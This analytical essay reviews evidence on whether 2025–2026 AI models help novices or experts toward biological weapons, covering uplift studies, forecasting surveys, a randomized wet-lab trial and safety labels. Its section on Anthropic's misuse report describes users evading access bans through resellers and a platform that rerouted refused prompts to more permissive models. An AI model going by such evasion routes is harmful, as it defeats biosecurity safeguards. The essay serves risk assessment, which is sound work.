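Four studies examined whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. In the earliest, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan one, and the researchers concluded that models would put pandemic agents within reach of untrained people. But nobody in the study tried the task with only the internet, so it couldn't show what the chatbots added. RAND made that comparison with 45 people and OpenAI with 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail to judge the result.

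Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk, but that it would be irresponsible to dismiss biological harm from AI, which they called "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They wanted researchers to study every step from a person's first intention to the release of an agent, instead of testing only what a model knows. Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, developers that strict rules on biology would burden, but anyone can check their account of the four studies.

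Small studies like these are weak evidence of safety. A trial with 50 people in each group would miss a rise in the success rate from 20% to 35% more often than not. The models tested were also old by summer 2025. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the review relied partly on company tests from early 2024, and that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. Peppin and colleagues added a short discussion of newer reasoning models to the final version of their review but did not change its conclusion.

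The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review prepared for governments, says that models can give detailed instructions, help people find laboratory errors and supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It reports that some experts think models make developing a weapon somewhat easier than the internet alone does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models did far better on computer-based tasks, often matching or beating experts. But the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that specialists who met in January 2026 still found uplift hard to quantify and lacked credible baselines. There is now good evidence that models help people with computer-based tasks, but much less about what those people could then do in a laboratory.

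### Information that is already public

In January 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology concluded that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because everything they offered was already on the internet. Barak thought this might have been true at the time.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, answered the argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in February 2026. He said that typing a question and getting a complete answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Public information can be useless to someone who doesn't know what to search for or can't tell a good source from a bad one.

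A better argument for the sceptics is that finding information is only an early step. How much this matters depends on who the model helps. Suppose half of would-be attackers find the information they need, and one in 100 of those succeeds in the laboratory, so that one in 200 succeeds overall. If a chatbot gives everyone the information, and the people it helps are as good in the laboratory as the others, the success rate doubles to one in 100, however hard the laboratory work is. But people who can't find or follow a scientific paper are probably worse than average at laboratory work. If none of them could do the laboratory work, the chatbot would make no difference to the success rate.

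### Laboratory skill and materials

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who thought that biological weapons were difficult to make. Two of them estimated how many Americans could misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, who works at two biology research organizations, estimated 40 to 70. The two disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorized work at night.

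Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and assumed that one in ten knows how to do the difficult step, one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and one in 100 people could work unsupervised for long enough. Those assumptions leave 40 to 70 people. If a model taught that step perfectly to everyone, his estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700 people. That is a large relative increase, but everyone else would still lack the equipment or privacy they need.

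*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper that introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, offers a partial reply. It argues that automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire may make equipment less of an obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people obtain what they lack. These points suggest the barrier will weaken over time, but they don't show how far it had weakened by July 2025.

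The sharper dispute is about tacit knowledge. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly treat it as a reliable barrier. The RAND version of their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), uses the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who made a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training but did difficult chemical work by reading online, making choices as he went and solving problems when something failed. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon.

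This argument, which Brent and McKelvey first posted in June 2025, is a good warning against assuming that people can learn laboratory work only through an apprenticeship, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI adds. Breivik succeeded without a chatbot, and his case was chosen because he succeeded, so it can't show how many people try such things and fail. He also did chemistry, not biology. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, reports that Brent and McKelvey think his work was harder than the laboratory work with viruses they had in mind. But even if a skilled reader judges a model's instructions to be correct, a beginner may not be able to follow them.

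Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also thinks the barrier is eroding. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in January 2026 for the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test had disproved the claim that AI could never overcome it. He complained that many security experts who still rely on the claim had never heard of the test, but conceded that it can't measure physical skills such as pipetting.

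Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" in two senses. Strictly, it means knowledge that nobody can put into words. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge" with questions that only people who had tried a protocol could be expected to answer. Somebody must have put that knowledge into words to write the answer options. Götting suspects that much of what scientists call tacit consists of many scattered facts that people can connect only after years of experience but a model can connect at once.

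Models can probably now supply much of this scattered knowledge, as Moulange argues, but the sceptics are probably right that a beginner still has to learn the rest by practice and can fail at it even with good advice. In a trial that Transformer described, a model from mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit on real laboratory tasks.

### Why attacks are so rare

David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism." The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to PhD level in biology and medicine every year, yet Olvera counts only one deadly bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

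Olvera's interviewees explained this by saying that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and protecting their own side would reveal the plan. For nearly any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI may also make those other attacks easier, so it won't necessarily make biological attacks more attractive by comparison. Manheim gave Olvera comments on her article, so his agreement with it is not fully independent.

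This reasoning fits people with practical goals better than people who want to kill as many strangers as possible. Moulange replies that intent is low but not zero. The Soviet Union produced biological weapons in large quantities, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to make them. He thinks AI could now correct some of the mistakes that held these groups back. Manheim likewise thought that the cult's 1995 nerve agent attack in Tokyo, which killed 14 people, could have been far worse if its members had planned the release better.

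Transformer quotes a more general version of this argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argues that people who want to cause mass death have so far mostly not known how, and that AI could give them some of that ability. If he is right, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, because they happened when a would-be attacker had to be an expert or recruit one.

Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, was more cautious. She told Transformer that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever occurred, far too few to show whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

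### GovAI's estimate

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, tries to estimate how much AI might change the danger from a lone attacker. Righetti identifies three technical barriers: knowing which virus could start an epidemic, making it in a laboratory, and carrying out an attack without being caught.

Righetti put the present chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He then imagined AI that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helped with planning. In that scenario, the chance rose to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti thought AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but he did not claim that any existing model had them.

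In his model, AI increases the number of people who can engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000. That is an elevenfold increase, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people have less biological training and he assumed that they would be less likely to try. He assumed that about three in ten million people with PhDs in laboratory biology would try in any year.

Righetti's figures also show why the lack of past attacks is weak evidence. He assumed that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which implies that without AI a capable lone attacker would appear roughly once every 130 years. With AI, one would appear about every 19 years, and a decade would still more likely than not pass without one. The record of the past few years would therefore probably look the same whether AI had left the barriers to an attack intact or badly weakened them.

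Nobody can measure how many biologists would attempt mass murder, so Righetti's ranges are wide. He thought the yearly risk with AI's help could be anywhere from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his work gave similar but slightly lower middle estimates, of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They were responding to his analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

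### Trained attackers and defenses outside AI

Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about novices. With AI's help, a disgruntled virologist is more likely to succeed in an attack than an untrained person. The main suspect in the anthrax letter attacks, for example, was one of the US government's leading anthrax experts, although nobody has proved that he did it.

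Moulange agreed and thought that people in the middle gain the most from AI, because the strongest state programs can already do terrible things without it and most novices would fail even with it. He suspected that companies had concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheaper to recruit for experiments than people with PhDs. He noted that companies had never shown that their models help novices, only that they couldn't rule it out.

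People disagree about who poses the main threat. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would make weapons easier to develop for less skilled people and states. National security experts don't necessarily know much about laboratory work, so the survey is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of whether it is justified.

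If Moulange is right, OpenAI's thresholds have a gap. High covers models that help novices make known threats, and Critical covers models that help experts make new ones. A model that greatly helped a trained biologist recreate a known pathogen might meet neither definition. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI expected it to help mainly people with laboratory experience, which is a reason both to doubt that it was High and to want safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards covered experts as well as novices, so the gap may affect which models get safeguards more than which users the safeguards cover.

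Manheim told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI, and Batalis thought that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve the most. In February 2026, for example, no US law required companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Such checks would work whichever model an attacker used, including a downloaded one. But Manheim also wanted developers to leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data. Götting and the specialists gathered by the Federation of American Scientists favored several imperfect layers of defense, including safeguards on models.

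### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people tried to use the company's models for biological research that could have supported weapons development. In all five, people got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not accuse them of intending harm.

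| Research | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier, an automated filter, blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weaker models | Mostly clerical help with data and study plans |
| Studying how poxviruses evade immunity | Did not block the request | A complete grant application in about an hour |
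| Cataloging and optimizing venom toxins | Largely did not interfere | Help building the catalog and the design software |
| Redesigning toxins for a national program | Largely did not interfere | Research help and progress reports |

The chikungunya case is the most informative about safeguards, because it shows that one company's safeguards can work as intended and still only send a determined user elsewhere. The blocked request led Anthropic's investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to the company's models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

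Anthropic said its classifiers had allowed most of the toxin work by design, because it had built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It concluded that no filter can reliably tell a medical project from a harmful one when the science is the same, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.

Céline Gounder, a physician who writes about public health, was alarmed that no US law had required Anthropic to look for or report such cases. The subtitle of Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, credits the company with "blocked five concerning chats". That is too generous, since the classifiers let most or all of the work through in three of the cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, and regretted that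 such efforts were voluntary.

Other experts thought the research might be innocent. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens were existing public health threats that scientists have good reason to study, and that military institutes, including American ones, do defensive research. He said the scientists might have hidden from Anthropic because they were part of a secret program, or because they wanted the best tools for their careers. He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program.

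The cases are good evidence of demand, because working scientists used resellers and false identities to get American models. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases also show that a company can detect some worrying work that nobody outside would see, but not what share it detects, because nobody knows how many similar users it missed.

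The five cases also can't measure uplift, because we don't know what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude, using their training, laboratories and other companies' models. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but the scientist might have written an equally good one in a month. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, and judged for itself how much its models had helped. It did not take them as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" that Claude was making worse. None of the cases involved a novice trying to make a weapon, so they provide almost no evidence on the question behind OpenAI's High label.

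Anthropic wrote in its report that its tests had clearly shown Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, to be well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This doesn't contradict the label Anthropic gave Opus 4, which concerned people with basic training. But if Moulange is right that trained people gain more from AI than novices do, the finding is mildly reassuring about novices too.

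### How far the doubts count against the label

Few people want to carry out a biological attack. This doesn't affect whether a model is High, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what novices could do with the model's help, regardless of how many would try. But it does weaken the argument that the safeguards are justified because an attack would do much more harm than they would, since it makes an attack less likely.

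The claim that the information was already public was a reasonable reason for doubt in early 2024 but a poor one by mid-2025, because models could by then help people interpret information and correct their mistakes.

The difficulty of laboratory work is a much better objection. If novices with ChatGPT agent would still have failed at the practical work, the agent was not High, whatever it scored on written tests. The sceptics' evidence makes it more likely than not that they would have failed. However, OpenAI had said only that the agent might be High, and the same evidence doesn't make that chance negligible. Anthropic has also described its ASL-3 decision as precautionary. Peppin and colleagues decline to dismiss the risk, which is compatible with both decisions.

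The doubts count more heavily against people who treated the label as a finding, as Nolan did in Fortune. They also make it harder to justify keeping the label indefinitely. Until someone runs a test that could rule out danger, a company can say of any capable model that it can't rule danger out. For laboratory skill, such a test means watching novices do the work.

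## What benchmarks, forecasts and trials with people show

On 26 June 2025, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a research non-profit called Active Site began such a test with 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and gave half of them AI models to help with the work. It did not publish the results until February 2026, so people judging OpenAI's decision in July 2025 had little to go on except written tests, small studies and expert opinion.

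### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was the written test that worried people most. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. Yet o3 got fewer than half the questions right. Each question lists four to ten statements about a laboratory problem, and the test gives credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. A blind guess would succeed between one time in 16 and one in 1,024, so the experts' average of about 22%, though low, is well above chance.

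The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague. A virologist whose cells keep dying would normally ask a colleague and spend more than half an hour on the problem, so the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage a little. But these limits are unlikely to explain all of its lead over 94% of specialists.

The larger problem is that the test leaves out much of what a novice would have to do. An expert wrote each question, so the model receives a clear description of the problem in the right technical terms. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter before asking for help, then recognize a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions also come with an image. In a real laboratory, the novice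 would have to take that picture, and in Active Site's trial 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

### What forecasters expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk from abilities like these. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

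The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most respondents expected no model to match that team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

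o3's early score doesn't show that the risk had risen to 1.5%. People who thought the score was years away probably imagined a model that was also much better than o3 at everything else. When o3 reached it early, they could have concluded either that the danger had arrived early or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

A later survey gives some support to the second reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had passed the mark, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

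Experts in the 2025 survey also estimated how much safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase from AI, if leading models also stayed proprietary and resisted jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

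OpenAI's safeguards are only a small part of that package, which also depends on other developers and on DNA manufacturers. The estimate is a good argument for adopting all these measures together, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI's monitors achieved alone. It is also an opinion about an event so rare that even very good forecasters have no record of predicting it.

### Novices answering questions with a model

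Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift*, a study of how people perform with and without models. In one group, ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. In the other, 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program worked on longer computer-based problems. Each of them typically did one problem, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

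With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which the study's summary wrongly describes as 4.16 times "more accurate".

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, again above the experts. This strongly supports Barak's claim that models had become more than a substitute for a search engine, because the novices without models could search freely and still got most answers wrong.

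The models alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%. The novices were evidently rejecting correct advice, accepting wrong advice or asking poor questions. They were also overconfident, and a confident mistake that loses one question on a written test can waste a week in a laboratory. When novices with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

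Models did not help novices on one long task, which asked questions about designing a virology experiment. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% with only the internet. The organizers had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the human participants' instructions, and models sometimes refused to help, so the result is uncertain. If it is right, models help much less when people already have the relevant source, because much of their value lies in finding it.

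The study's most quoted finding about safeguards is that 89.6% of the people with models reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, according to its summary. The claim in the full text is weaker. It is that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty" in their written comments, which were analyzed with the help of AI models. The 89.6% would therefore also include anyone who didn't mention difficulty because they never asked for anything a model would refuse. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so many of the questions gave models little reason to refuse.

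The finding also provides little evidence about the protections that came with the High label. OpenAI had not treated the study's main OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, as High. Claude Opus 4 did have Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, but only 11% of participants used it. The finding does show that ordinary safeguards in mid-2025 rarely hindered novices working on hard biology questions.

### Active Site's trial

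*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which novices did hands-on biology work. Earlier published studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer. Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The internet-only condition is close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High.

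Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants used harmless materials and produced a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find methods, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included many they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

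People in the model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The models available at the start included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance.

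That measure was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. The rates for each task, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the full paper, are more mixed.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
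| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would arise about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% standard. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and met the standard, and people with models finished the task about six days sooner on average. However, the researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one could easily have looked impressive by chance.

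After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the interval includes a small loss. They also divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the early ones.

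Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, people using models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and one of its staff sat on the trial's advisory board. AI companies benefit from a result showing little danger. But advance registration and blind judging would have made it difficult to skew the result, and the companies themselves had been publicly warning of danger.

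### How much the trial could have missed

The trial's planners designed it to detect a large effect and assumed that participants would succeed fairly often. They expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to show. The tasks proved much harder than they expected.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least 13 people with access to models had succeeded. That would have been 17% of them, or 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

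Chance can push the number above or below that line, so a trial of this size can miss a real effect. If the true success rate without models was 6.6% and models doubled it to 13.2%, the trial would have detected the improvement only about 29% of the time. If models tripled it to 19.7%, it would have done so about 73% of the time. Hong and colleagues give similar figures, 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling. The trial would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

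The trial would probably have detected a threefold rise but missed a twofold one. A reader could easily take "no significant difference" as stronger reassurance than the result supports.

The result is still more informative than a bare "not significant", because it leaned slightly against models helping. Nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. The chance of exactly that split among nine finishers is about 24% if models made no difference, about 10% if they doubled a novice's chances of finishing, and about 4% if they tripled them. The split therefore favors "no effect" over a doubling by about two and a half to one, and over a tripling by about six and a half to one.

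Greenblatt's 35% for o3 can serve as a starting point, although he was estimating something less specific. Someone who saw a 35% chance that models double novices' success, and otherwise expected no effect, should have lowered that chance to about 18% after seeing the split. Had they seen a 35% chance of tripling instead, they should have lowered it to about 8%.

### Why the results look so different

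Novices with models got about three and a half times as many answers right as those without in one study but did no better overall in the other, although the models came from the same period. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a University of Virginia commentary on both studies, treats them as complementary. The results are compatible because the studies gave people different tasks.

The trial is weaker evidence than it seems for the sceptics' argument that knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Growing cells was supposed to be a skill that people learn from a mentor, but more than half the internet group managed it alone. Assembling DNA, the only task on which the model group did worse than the internet group, depends much more on making correct choices at a computer before starting, which a language model ought to be able to help with.

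In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis from SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. They examined the step of choosing which pieces of DNA to join. The original paper had counted 56 people with models as getting this right because they had requested the correct pieces, but many had also requested several others and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks show that 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt. Of those, 29 also used the right method, and 12 of the 29 succeeded.

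The new count suggests that more of the problem lay in people's choices and less in their bench work. Among people who had made the right choices, 41% succeeded at the bench, compared with about one in five on the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the new rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic, since people who choose correctly are probably also more careful at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, which better models could correct without anyone becoming more skillful.

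SecureBio had a position to defend, because a week earlier Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had argued on its behalf, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection. But the new count is based on participants' notebooks, and it mainly shows that some failures people might blame on poor manual skill were failures of planning.

How novices used the models also explains some of the gap. Both studies found that people got less out of the models than they could have. In the trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know when an answer is incomplete or what to ask next. A test such as the VCT avoids that difficulty because an expert writes the questions.

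Time and feedback may also have helped the internet group catch up. Participants in this trial could see when their cells died, look for another video and try again the next day, whereas people who get a written question wrong usually never find out. Over eight weeks, someone with a good search engine can learn from repeated failures a lot of what a model would have explained on the first day.

Many experts did not foresee these results. Before they came out, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the forecasts give some reason to doubt specialists' judgments of how much a model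 would help a beginner, which OpenAI partly relied on with ChatGPT agent.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size seems about right for one small trial that tested a single part of the path to an attack.

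These studies also come from a small group of people. Righetti helped write the 2025 forecasting survey and the trial. SecureBio built the VCT, worked on the Scale AI study and reanalyzed the trial, and one of its researchers was on the committee that decided which participants had followed the protocol. Few people have the skills for this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and the results did not all agree. But if these researchers share a mistaken assumption, it could affect all of the studies.

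### What this means for the July 2025 decision

The trial is fairly direct evidence about the models released around the same time as ChatGPT agent. It doesn't mention the agent, but in OpenAI's own tests the agent scored close to o3, which participants could use from the first day. The agent's better search ability might have helped with the DNA task, where people went wrong by following bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it would have.

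On balance, the trial makes it less likely that ChatGPT agent met the High threshold. Help that leaves novices about as likely to finish the work as they were with YouTube is hard to call "meaningful". The trial is not conclusive, partly because OpenAI has never said how large an improvement would count. The pooled estimate suggests that the models of mid-2025 may have met a threshold of a 1.4-fold improvement, but they almost certainly did not meet one of around fivefold.

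The trial's setting also made the work easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and every material, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to join them into one continuous process. But participants had eight weeks, received four hours of training in using models, and could not do homework. A real attacker could take longer, study at home, work with others and practice getting good answers from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

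OpenAI could not have known the trial's results when it released the agent, because the trial had started three weeks earlier and the results were seven months away. A co-author who described the trial's lessons for METR (2026) noted that four leading models appeared while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took four people more than a year to set up and carry out. It cost $1.9 million, which is not much for a large AI company. The main shortage is of people who can run such studies.

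The same co-author argued that companies should build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to develop and improve with use. OpenAI gave a similar reason for labeling GPT-5 High. The co-author held this view despite having just helped produce the best evidence that the danger was smaller than many experts thought, so the trial is weak evidence that the July precaution was a mistake.

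There is now a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the label was too cautious for the mid-2025 models. OpenAI has not removed the label from any of them.

### Laboratory results since then

UK AISI reached a more worrying conclusion from its own studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. The institute also said that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

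Neither finding contradicts the trial. Writing a protocol is a planning task, and the Scale AI study also found large gains in planning. Novices can sometimes succeed at difficult laboratory tasks without AI, as five people in Active Site's internet group did. The High label depends on how many more novices succeed with a model than without one.

OpenAI has published laboratory results, but the two best known measure something else. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a common DNA-copying procedure 79 times more efficient. Trained scientists carried out each suggestion and reported back, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). This is impressive evidence that a model can improve experiments when competent people carry them out. It fits the view that experienced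 people gain more from models than beginners do, although the experiment had no comparison group of scientists working without GPT-5.

In the second result, automation replaced some of the manual lab work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run with the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. If a machine does the pipetting, a novice's lack of manual skill matters much less. The novice would still need access to such a laboratory, and its owner would have a chance to notice what was being made. For now, it therefore makes sense to put checks at the companies that own automated laboratories.

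The trial's models are also long out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task and cope better with badly written questions. Those were two of the main problems holding back the group that used models. But the new analysis covered only the models' advice, and nobody followed that advice in the lab.

Newer models still have trouble with some parts of laboratory research. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records of 20 real research projects, up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step. The criteria are based on what the scientists actually chose, so a different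 but reasonable plan could score badly. With a one-sentence hint, the models often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an experienced biologist could get much better help from them than a beginner could.

OpenAI has also begun to test this kind of ordinary laboratory judgment. In November 2026 it introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images (OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). Beginners most need good advice in these situations, so the tasks are closer to the problem than most older question sets, although no beginners take part in them.

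Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models improve. Asked to predict a repeat in 2026, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to finish the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may well be too low, because they were made before anyone had shown how much of the failure came from bad advice, and experts had earlier expected models' VCT results at least five years later than they came. If a repeat found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%. A trial of the same size could easily detect that difference.
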